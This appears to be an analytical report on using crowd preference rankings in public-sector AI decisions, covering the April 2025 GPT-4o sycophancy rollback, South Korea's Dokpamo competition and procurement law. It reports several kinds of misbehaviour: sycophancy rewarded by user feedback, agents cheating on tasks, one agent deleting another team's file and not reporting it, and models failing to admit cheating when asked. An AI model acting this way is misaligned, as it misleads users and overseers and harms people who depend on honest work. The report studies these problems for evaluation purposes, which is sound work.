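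A user may prefer a false answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the model had made up) and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining a refusal made people much happier with it, but their average satisfaction stayed slightly below that of people who had received no refusals. A model that declines to give a gold price it cannot look up may therefore lose votes to one that makes up a figure.

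When voters miss errors, the rating gap between models shrinks. Suppose two models write equally well, but one gets 5% of its answers wrong and the other 15%. If voters caught every error and otherwise chose at random, the more accurate model would win 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 rating points. If they caught one error in five, it would win 51%, a lead of 7 points. By Pasch's estimate, the less accurate model could make up those 7 points by writing answers about 0.15 standard deviations longer.

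At a benefits office, a model with an error rate of 15% instead of 5% could wrongly tell many more people that they do not qualify. Specialists would easily find this difference by checking a few hundred answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, which has far more user feedback than any public agency, has also been misled by what users liked. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

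OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, rating those answers with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

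The update went through several checks before release:

- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, whereas the people at risk here were ordinary users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the results suggested that people liked the new version. Such trials look at thumbs ratings, usage patterns and preferences between answers shown side by side, as on Arena.
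- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update, giving the favourable numbers more weight than the experts' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

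This account comes from the company that made the mistake, and the company did not say how much each change contributed. Thumbs ratings also differ from Arena votes because users rate a single answer and know which product it came from. But flattery could win votes in a blind comparison for the same reason it earned approval in ChatGPT. The person being flattered also judges the answer, and may do so long before acting on bad advice.

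### Arena ranks beside cheating rates

Users may see even less of what matters when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A user who saw only the freed space might well have been satisfied.

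The table lists models' cheating rates alongside their places in Arena's text ranking. The November places come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and the place for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from the September edition. The 4.1% cheating rate for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

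| Model | Place on Arena | Week in 2026 | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 16–22 November | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th | 16–22 November | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8th (preliminary) | 31 August–6 September | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | joint 18th | 16–22 November | 18.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, but apparently was not yet ranked on Arena. Gray Swan's report on it is dated 17 November, and IT之家 did not list it among that week's three major new entries.

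Four models, three of them from Google, are too few to show how preference and cheating are related in general. In four of the six possible pairs, the model with the better Arena rank also cheated less. If rank and cheating were unrelated, at least four pairs would still fit this pattern 37.5% of the time, and all six would fit it once in 24 times.

The table still shows that a high Arena rank does not guarantee an honest agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the top ten but had the highest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked one place higher in a different week, cheated about one-fifteenth as often.

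Smaller differences in cheating deserve more caution. Gray Swan averages the results of 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, but Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach its rate. The Arena entries also specify how much the models reasoned before answering, while Gray Swan's headline figures give only the models' names, so the settings may not match. Arena's separate ranking for agents would be a closer comparison than its text ranking.

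Other safety tests can produce a different order. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI tested older models on different tasks, so its result does not contradict Gray Swan's. An agency should therefore look for a test that resembles its own work.

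Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A tester needs access to the agent's actions, which an ordinary voter may never see.

### Where preference is the right measure

Arena's founders did not offer its votes as a measure of safety, and its defenders can fairly say that no test should have to measure everything. Officials who treat a high rank as evidence of safety are misusing the ranking.

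That defence covers the ranking itself, but official use of it would also change what developers aim for. If a place in the top ten helped win public contracts, the 12 points a model loses by refusing 5% more prompts would cost its developer money. The developer could regain the points by removing needless refusals, which would be an improvement, or by answering harmful requests. The ranking would reward both, so an agency using it would need a separate safety test to tell them apart.

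Preference is the right measure when an agency wants to know how readers react. If the people who receive a letter find it cold or confusing, no expert can show that they are wrong. The same is true when people find a chatbot hard to use or an explanation of a tax rule unclear. To prevent style from hiding errors, an agency can have specialists remove inaccurate answers before readers compare the rest.

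User preferences can even help improve refusals. In Pasch's data, an ethical refusal that was one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, perhaps because it gave reasons or suggested alternatives. An agency's lawyers could decide which questions its chatbot must decline, and its users could then choose the clearest wording for those refusals.

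## South Korea's use of a public panel to allocate state computing power

In August 2026, 185 ordinary South Koreans helped to decide which AI developers would keep their state-funded computing power. Their ratings made up a tenth of the score in a competition between four companies for a prize worth tens of billions of won. The French state, by contrast, publishes compar:IA's ranking but does not act on it.

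### The competition and its prize

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the competition, known in Korean as Dokpamo, to obtain foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products can be built on) that Korean companies develop themselves. Money Today's *National AI team's second-round selection looms… Will 'global benchmark' be the variable?* explains that a company must design and train its own model rather than simply adapt a foreign one. The stated goal is to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

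The competition started with five teams. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, then changed its rules to admit a start-up, Motif Technologies, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Motif joined Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research in the second stage, which would eliminate one team.

Each of the three remaining teams would get the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The Asia Business Daily (2026) gives the previous allocation as 768. Renting the chips costs the state about 40 billion won per team, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*. A third stage is due to reduce the teams to two.

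The second stage had 100 marks:

- Benchmarks carried 40. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a private company's index of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills, supplied 25 of these. The other 15 came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body.
- Ten outside experts gave up to 35 for each team's technology, results, plans and likely contribution to the economy.
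- Users gave up to 25, of which 15 came from professional users and 10 from citizens.

The professional users were 49 heads of AI start-ups, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The citizens' panel was new in this stage.

### How the citizens' panel worked

Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 1,400 people did. The ministry picked 200 at random within age and sex quotas taken from the population register, and 185 of them took part. *'K-AI' 성능 국민이 평가…정부, 일반 심사단 200명 모집* (김, 2026) describes a plan for the panel to use all four models between 8 and 11 August and give each an absolute rating. Panel members therefore did not choose between pairs of answers, as Arena voters do.

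This design avoided several weaknesses of an open website. Nobody could cast extra votes, and pensioners' share of places matched their share of the population. Even with quotas, the panel was not a random sample of Koreans, because every member had volunteered to test AI models. People who avoid AI were unlikely to apply, whatever their age.

If all four models were poor, a panel using absolute ratings could give them all low marks, whereas a pairwise ranking would still have a winner. Differences in how harshly people mark, the usual objection to absolute ratings, matter less when everyone rates every model, since a harsh marker lowers all four scores.

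The ministry's evaluators knew which company had made each model, as 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported in November. Arena and compar:IA both hide this information to guard against bias. SK Telecom is a national mobile operator and LG is a household name, so a panel member could have formed an opinion of either company before using its model.

### The scores

The ministry eventually released every team's marks, and *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists them in full. Motif's split between professionals and citizens comes from Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, who obtained Motif's results on the day of the announcement. The starred figures are calculated by subtraction from the published totals and averages.

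| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Professional users (15) | Citizens (10) | All users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5* | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 10.8* | 7.3* | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 11.3* | 7.6 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark score and the worst score from every group of people. It went out, and the other three advanced.

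The official weights are a misleading guide to what separated the teams, because a part of the test affects the order only as far as its scores differ. The experts controlled 35 marks, but their highest and lowest scores were 2.4 apart. Users controlled 25 marks, and their scores were spread over 5.0, so they had about twice as much effect on the gap between top and bottom. Scores on the NIA test, which included safety among its seven subjects, were spread over only 0.7, so a company that did badly on safety would have lost very little.

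### Whether the users decided the result

Removing each group of users from the totals shows how much the result depended on them.

| Team | Full total | Without citizens | Without professionals | Without any users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 51.5 |
| Upstage | 69.9 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 51.8 |
| LG AI Research | 69.0 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Motif | 65.8 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 51.7 |

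Without the user scores, Motif would have finished second, a tenth of a mark behind Upstage, and LG would have lost its chips.

Ryu Je-myeong, the vice minister who announced the result, said the citizens' ratings had not influenced the outcome (Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?*). The scores support this. LG's score without the citizens' ratings was 61.4, so Motif would have needed more than 9.7 marks from the professionals to overtake it, but they gave it 8.4.

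But by the same test, the professionals did not change the outcome either. Without their scores, Motif would still have been last, by 0.3. Either group's scores were enough to eliminate Motif, which would have survived only if both were removed. An official who checks each part of a score separately can therefore conclude that no part mattered, even when user opinion as a whole changed the winner of a 40-billion-won prize.

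These calculations assume that the companies would have built the same models under different rules. The companies knew the scoring weights in advance, and a team judged only by benchmarks and experts might have put less effort into making its model pleasant to use.

The way the ministry converted benchmark scores affected the result as much as the user ratings did. Motif scored 47 on the AAII and LG scored 31, but the ministry multiplied each score by 0.25 to give a mark out of 25, which reduced Motif's lead from 16 points to four marks. The world's best models scored only in the low sixties at the time, so no model could have earned about nine of the 25 marks. If the ministry had given the best of the four models full marks and scaled the others relative to it, Motif would have beaten LG by about one mark overall with the same user ratings.

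Motif complained about this conversion. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended it, arguing that nobody knows what a given gap on the AAII means in practice. 이 added that the index tests only English and that every team would start training for it if it alone decided the result. A 25% weight on a 100-point scale means multiplying by 0.25, so the ministry did nothing odd. Still, both methods are defensible, and they eliminate different companies.

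The benchmark is not a neutral standard for judging the users either. AfterQuery, an American company that sells data for improving a model's weak areas, described itself as Motif's only data partner and advertised the model's results on tests that include two current components of the AAII, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*. Motif's chief executive replied that the data was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent, not its score. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of memorised answers. Suspicions that a model was trained to raise its benchmark score are a reason to include users in the evaluation as well.

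### Chance, brand names and the gap behind Motif

The ministry published its scores to one decimal place without margins of error, and it withheld the individual ratings that outsiders could have used to calculate them. Outsiders can still work out some limits on those margins.

If the citizens' score is an average of ratings on a 10-point scale, no member can have rated LG and Motif more than 10 points apart. The published gap of 1.9 would then have a 95% margin of error of at most about 1.4, so Motif's low score with the citizens was not due to chance in which applicants the ministry drew. The professionals scored Motif 2.9 marks below LG. Chance could explain that gap only if the difference between each professional's scores for the two had a standard deviation of more than 10 marks out of 15, which is hard to believe.

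The experts' verdict is less reliable because there were only ten of them. Their 2.4-mark gap between LG and Motif would be within the margin of error if their individual verdicts had a standard deviation above about 3.4 marks out of 35. The Gachon column, which otherwise supported the ministry, also called this sample thin.

A margin of error does not account for the effect of showing users the names. Motif finished 3.2 marks behind LG overall and 4.8 behind among users, so hiding the names would have saved Motif only if they accounted for at least two-thirds of the gap among users. The scores suggest that the names had a smaller effect. Upstage is also a start-up, but users scored it within a mark of the two large companies. Both groups of users, the public and the heads of AI start-ups, also scored Motif about a quarter below the average of its three rivals. The start-up heads presumably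 knew Motif better than the public did, and would have penalised it less if unfamiliarity had been the main problem.

That is indirect evidence, and a blind test would have provided direct evidence at little cost. The start-up heads may also have had reasons to favour one team, since the companies they were rating could be their suppliers or competitors.

Users might instead have disliked the software around Motif's model. An executive at a Korean data company pointed out in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, that ratings can depend on the interface and connected tools as well as on the model. An agency buying a finished service can fairly mark a bidder down for a poor interface, but that is a worse reason to withhold chips for training a foundation model, because a company can replace an interface much faster than it can train a model.

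### The dispute over secret scores

On 18 August the ministry named the three teams that advanced. For each part of the test, it published only the average score and the gap between first and last place. Ryu said that naming a winner in each part would do little good because the differences between the teams were so small. The ministry also worried about the companies' reputations. Publishing the category winners after the first stage had raised those companies' profile more than their scores justified and risked stigmatising the others, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*.

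Critics replied that a taxpayer-funded project needed more openness. On 20 August the ministry published the top scorer in each part, but still no totals. Small differences are a problem for anyone who publishes a ranking, but publishing margins of error deals with it better than withholding scores. The ministry could have used them to show that the order of the first three teams meant little, without hiding how the fourth lost.

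Motif at first accepted its elimination but objected nine days later, as *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) reported. It requested the detailed scores, the experts' reasons and a reassessment, and asked whether the user tests had been blind. It also said it would not enter the third stage whatever the answer. The other teams agreed to disclosure, and the ministry released all the scores that evening, 27 August. The ministry noted that no team had objected when it sent them the final rules before the test.

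On 10 September the agency that administers the project notified Motif that it had dismissed the objection, in a document that reportedly gave no specific reasons (김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). The ministry said it would explain the reasons to Motif separately. A ministry official had already said that the review would concentrate on unfairness in procedure and form. Motif's main complaints were about measurement, so such a review could find nothing wrong with the procedure without determining whether users had rated the models or the brands.

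### What may change in the final stage

Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on the day of the objection that the government would consider improving the evaluation. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, reported a plan to consult the teams and adjust the third stage's criteria as the technology changes. The 40/35/25 split may also change, since one of the remaining companies said the government had never called it fixed (서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*).

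By 3 November the ministry and the three teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names from the users. An industry source expected them to, but the ministry had not confirmed it. Officials had earlier doubted that hiding names would work, because users can identify a model by asking it questions. The ministry could record the panel's conversations and discard those in which users try this, as Arena does.

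The Gachon professor went further and proposed replacing impressions with repeatable measurements, such as how often a model completes a set task. Such measurements would suit the parts of usability that have a right answer, but the ministry would still need a panel to judge how clear a model's explanations are.

The teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February. Chance will matter more than it did in August if the three remaining teams are still as close as they were then, when 0.9 marks separated second and third place. If individual verdicts on the gap between two teams have a standard deviation of 2 marks among citizens and 3 among professionals and experts, and the panels are the same size as before, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.3 marks from the citizens, 0.9 from the professionals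 and 2.1 from the experts. The combined margin would be about 2.3 marks, well over the 0.9-mark gap that would decide who keeps the chips.

On those assumptions, the ministry would gain little from enlarging the citizens' panel and much more from adding experts. It would also need to choose those experts carefully. A parliamentary audit in October found that five of the eight evaluators in the round that admitted Motif had served on earlier panels for the project, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Three of those five had helped eliminate Naver Cloud and NC AI.

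A close contest would also give companies a reason to get their supporters onto the citizens' panel. If a tenth of the applicants were one company's employees or fans, random selection would make them about a tenth of the panel. If each gave that company's model 10 and a close rival's 0, they would shift the gap between the two by about one mark, enough to reverse a difference the size of August's between second and third place. In August, when 1,400 people applied, this would have taken about 140 supporters and no technical skill, because the names were visible. The ministry could ask applicants about their ties to the teams. It could also hide the names, so that any remaining supporters would have to work out which model was theirs.

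## What procurement rules let a buyer do with a ranking

In South Korea, the agency that administered the AI competition also ruled on Motif's objection to it. In the US and the EU, a bidder for a public contract can take such a complaint to an outside body, and the law limits the criteria a buyer may use. A buyer there who relies on a crowd preference ranking must therefore be able to justify using it to that body.

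### The American rules

Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency must award a contract "based solely on the factors specified in the solicitation", the document that invites bids. The Code also limits conditions that restrict competition to what the agency's needs require. Bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, or go to court.

The White House budget office has issued two memos on buying AI. The first, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), orders agencies to test bidders' systems "to the greatest extent practicable". It covers solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which should resemble the data the system will handle and stay hidden from the vendor. Arena's votes don't meet these requirements, because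 people outside the agency write the prompts and developers can obtain samples of them.

The second memo, M-26-04, carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. In this memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to request a model card from each vendor, which often includes benchmark scores. Agencies may also ask for scores on helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. Helpfulness is close to what Arena's voters judge, so a vendor could submit its Arena score as evidence of it. A footnote lets agencies use these disclosures to compare offers only if the solicitation includes relevant factors. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

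Neither memo mentions Arena or any other preference ranking. An individual agency could still have included one in a tender, because agencies choose the evaluation factors for each solicitation.

Federal policy instead favours hands-on testing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try leading models before choosing one (GSA, *AI in action*, 2025). It was free until September 2026, when GSA introduced a platform fee plus usage costs (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced that a federal centre for AI standards would help GSA evaluate models "within real-world user workflows". GSA says the centre will also help it select and interpret benchmarks, so a preference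 ranking could still become one of several inputs.

Some purchases involve no comparison. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would buy Anthropic's Claude without open competition while it prepared a wider tender, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The department argued that only Claude could continue its existing service. A high rank could not have justified the award. One exception to open competition in the U.S. Code (2023) applies when only one responsible source can meet the need, and a ranking of closely matched models suggests that several could.

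### The European rules

In the EU, Directive 2014/24/EU governs most public contracts above certain values. Two sets of its rules would apply to AI rankings, although the directive does not mention them.

Technical specifications are the features a product must have. They must give bidders equal access and must not create unjustified obstacles to competition. Award criteria, which a buyer uses to choose among acceptable bids, must be linked to the subject of the contract and allow effective competition. The buyer must also be able to verify the information bidders supply on these criteria.

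The European Commission scheduled a 2026 proposal to revise the procurement rules. The 2014 directive applies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a replacement.

### "Must rank in Arena's top ten"

This clause is the hardest of the three to defend because it excludes every other model. According to a GAO decision republished by OrangeSlices AI, an agency whose condition is challenged must show that the condition is reasonably necessary, with reasons that "withstand logical scrutiny".

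An excluded bidder would have several grounds for a challenge. In November 2026, for example, the maker of the 24th-placed model could have argued that its rank interval, 9 to 50, overlapped the top ten. One company can also fill several of the ten places, as Google did that month when it held the top three in the version without style control. And because Arena ranks only public models, the clause excludes any model built solely for government use, however good it is.

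It is hard to see why the tenth model would meet an agency's needs and the eleventh would not, even if the agency replies that M-25-22 encourages it to seek state-of-the-art AI. Only 39 points separated first and 20th place in November.

A case about brand names supports the same conclusion. According to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*, the Department of Agriculture accepted only offers of Microsoft products, and GAO upheld a protest because the department had not explained why other products would not meet its needs. A clause that admits only the top ten models works much like a list of ten permitted products, although GAO might not classify it as a brand-name restriction.

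In the US, the bidder would have to complain before the deadline for bids. GAO normally rejects later complaints about published terms.

In the EU, a bidder could argue that a rank is not a feature of the product, because an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten between the bid and the award. But national time limits may bar a late complaint about the terms.

### "Rank earns up to 10 points"

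Awarding points for rank is easier to defend because a low-ranked model can still win. According to another PubKGroup case summary, GAO has held that scored criteria do not unduly restrict competition merely because some bidders cannot earn every point. In a dispute over a Navy flight contract, which PubKGroup also summarised, GAO accepted criteria that favoured the existing contractor.

The agency still needs a reason for the criterion. When GSA sought maintenance services for 17 sites in Georgia, it planned to mark down companies without experience at sites at least 200 miles apart. Crowell & Moring's *Bid Protest* (2024) reports that GAO upheld a protest from Wilson 5, a small business. According to LexBlog, GSA had called its terms reasonable without explaining why. An agency buying a general chatbot for the public could give a plausible reason for scoring Arena rank, since its users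 would resemble Arena's voters more than most users would. A tax office buying a tool for auditors would struggle to justify the same criterion.

The agency also needs to justify how it converts ranks to points. Suppose first place earns 10 points, second place 9, and so on down to 1 point for tenth place. The model ranked 20th in November would earn nothing. If the agency instead gave points in proportion to each model's predicted vote share against the leader, with 10 points for an even split, the same model would earn 8.9.

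The first formula can also be expensive. Suppose price carries 40 of 100 points, and each bidder's price score is 40 times the lowest price divided by that bidder's price. If the bids are otherwise equal, the top-ranked model could cost 29% more than the tenth-ranked one and still tie with it. The agency would pay that premium for a lead that, in November, corresponded to at most 56% of the votes between the two models.

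In the US, a losing bidder cannot challenge the ranking clause after the award, but it can challenge how the agency applied it. Arena publishes many rankings that change often, so "rank" could refer to the text or coding leaderboard, with or without style control, on the date of the bid or the award. The solicitation should specify which ranking and date apply, and how to treat preliminary scores and statistical ties. It should also require bidders to offer the same model version that was ranked, because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to Arena differed from the one it released.

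Departing from those terms would risk a successful protest. In July 2026 GAO upheld a protest because the Department of Veterans Affairs had not followed its own evaluation criteria, according to *GAO Sustains Protest of VA's Past Performance Evaluation* (Marx, 2026).

An agency that promised to judge "technical quality" and then consulted Arena without telling bidders would also be vulnerable to a bid protest. GAO decisions collected in Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)* allow an agency to use unstated considerations that fall logically within a stated criterion, but not to give any of them more importance than bidders could reasonably expect.

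An EU bidder would question whether strangers' votes on their own prompts are linked to the contract, and whether the buyer can verify them. compar:IA's public votes would be easier to verify than Arena's. After the buyer announces its decision, a losing bidder usually has at least ten days to seek a review before the buyer signs the contract.

### "Rank used only to draw up a list for testing"

Whether this clause is legal depends on how the agency treats models not on the list. If the agency uses the ranking before the tender to learn which products exist, and then lets anyone bid, the ranking excludes nobody. US law requires market research at this stage, and the EU directive allows buyers to consult the market as long as they do not distort competition.

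If only listed models can compete, the clause has the same effect as the first one. An American vendor could argue that the agency had restricted competition without showing that its needs required the restriction. M-25-22 would support the vendor's case because it directs agencies to seek out new entrants where appropriate, and new entrants are the least likely to have a settled rank.

Some EU procedures let a buyer narrow the field in stages, but the criteria for choosing companies concern the bidder's ability to do the work, not the product's popularity. Once bids are in, the buyer must narrow them down using its published award criteria, so a ranking used at that stage would have to meet the same tests as a clause that awards points for rank.

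A fair list may also be too long to test. In compar:IA's June table, 28 models had rank intervals that overlapped the top ten, and even a short blind trial of that many would take a lot of work. The agency could shorten the list by first checking price, hosting and security requirements. It should then let any other vendor that meets those requirements ask for a test.

### A blind trial with the agency's own staff

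An agency can avoid most of these arguments by collecting its own votes. Staff write prompts from their daily work, compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the one they would rather use. The test is clearly linked to the contract, and the agency controls the voting, the settings and the version of each model.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference the agency wants to detect. If a share p of staff choices would favour the better model, the number of independent comparisons needed is:

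n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

Using 1.96 in the formula gives the trial at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Using 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The formula gives about 780 comparisons for a true preference of 55% and about 195 for 60%. If a quarter of comparisons end in a tie, the 780 rises to about 1,040.

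The formula also assumes that every comparison comes from a different person. Repeat votes reflect the same person's tastes, so they raise the number of comparisons needed, as they do on compar:IA. The table applies the same correction, again with a correlation of 0.05 between one person's votes. The agency would see that correlation if individuals' preference for a model typically varied by about 11 percentage points around the average.

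| Staff taking part | Comparisons each to detect a 55% preference | Comparisons each to detect a 60% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible | 19 |
| 50 | 68 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 |

Twenty people cannot supply enough information to detect a 55% preference, because even unlimited votes from them carry only as much information as 20/0.05, or 400, independent votes. Recruiting more people helps far more than asking the same people for more votes. The exception is a small office where those 20 people are the only users. The agency then has no wider group to estimate, so extra votes from each person do show what the office prefers.

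Prompts need variety for the same reason. A thousand votes on the same ten prompts would mostly show which model handles those ten better.

A trial with 100 staff is feasible. The graduate students who checked Arena votes took three to five minutes for each comparison, so 13 comparisons would take each person about an hour. New models can come out before a slow trial ends. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, makes a similar point about lengthy trials and presents USAi as a way to avoid them.

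The number of finalists affects the cost more. Four finalists form six pairs, and testing all six pairs directly would take about 4,700 independent comparisons. A buyer can spend less by removing unsuitable models first and running the preference trial on the last two.

Losing bidders can challenge a trial too, so the solicitation should state how many comparisons will be made, how ties will be treated and how many points a given result will earn. Staff who already use one vendor's model may recognise its style, so the agency should record which models each person uses and check whether this affects the result. It should also keep the prompts secret until the trial begins. A vendor that hosts its own model will see the prompts during the test, so the agency should run all the finalists' models at the same time or, where possible, on its own systems.

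### What the trial must measure besides preference

Judging accuracy requires specialists, who should check answers against known facts without seeing which model wrote them. To tell a model with a 5% error rate from one with 15%, they would need to check about 140 answers from each, far fewer than a preference trial requires. The test should include some questions that have no reliable answer, because M-26-04 calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty and ordinary users tend to prefer a confident made-up answer to a refusal.

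Security works better as a pass-or-fail requirement than as a scored criterion, because a pleasant writing style cannot make up for a leak of personal data. US agencies must complete a security authorisation for an AI system before they deploy it. Testers should also hide instructions in documents, such as an order to reveal another citizen's file, and check whether the model follows them.

Accessibility can conflict with what voters like. Emoticons, tables and heavy formatting may please sighted readers but be tedious to hear through a screen reader, the software many blind people use to read text aloud. Buyers should have people who rely on such tools complete real tasks with each finalist. US law requires federal agencies to buy accessible technology, and the EU procurement directive normally requires buyers to consider accessibility in their specifications.

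The agency should calculate cost from the trial itself, using the price it will pay once any introductory offer ends. The health department gave its staff Claude after Anthropic had offered it to agencies for $1 a year. That discount was due to end on 31 October 2026, less than two weeks after the department announced its noncompetitive award. If a vendor charges by the amount of text, a model that wins votes with answers 40% longer also costs 40% more for that text.

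The agency can reuse the tests after the award, with fresh prompts if the vendor has seen the old ones. M-25-22 suggests evaluating a system every three or six months. A GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 lets the government run its own automated assessments of a model's truthfulness and safety and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The vendor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less truthful.

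## Whether a ranking could decide which models a law covers

Unlike procurement rules, which govern one purchase at a time, a safety law has to specify which of all models carry extra duties, including models that nobody has built yet. Most such laws use a compute threshold, which is a set number of operations used to train a model. Compute thresholds have well-known faults, which raises the question of whether a measure of performance, such as an Arena score, would work better.

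### Why laws count training operations

The EU AI Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (basic computer calculations). California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

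A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That model would be over the European line and under the Californian one.

Developers can make this calculation before they start training, so a law can impose duties early. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any company that has "initiated the training" of a large enough model. Computing power is expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. A developer also can't lower the figure by changing how its model talks.

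The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of performance every year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 3.3 years, so an equally capable model could fall well below California's threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model reason for longer before it replies, and training totals miss much of what these methods add.

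Others object that the thresholds cover too much. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

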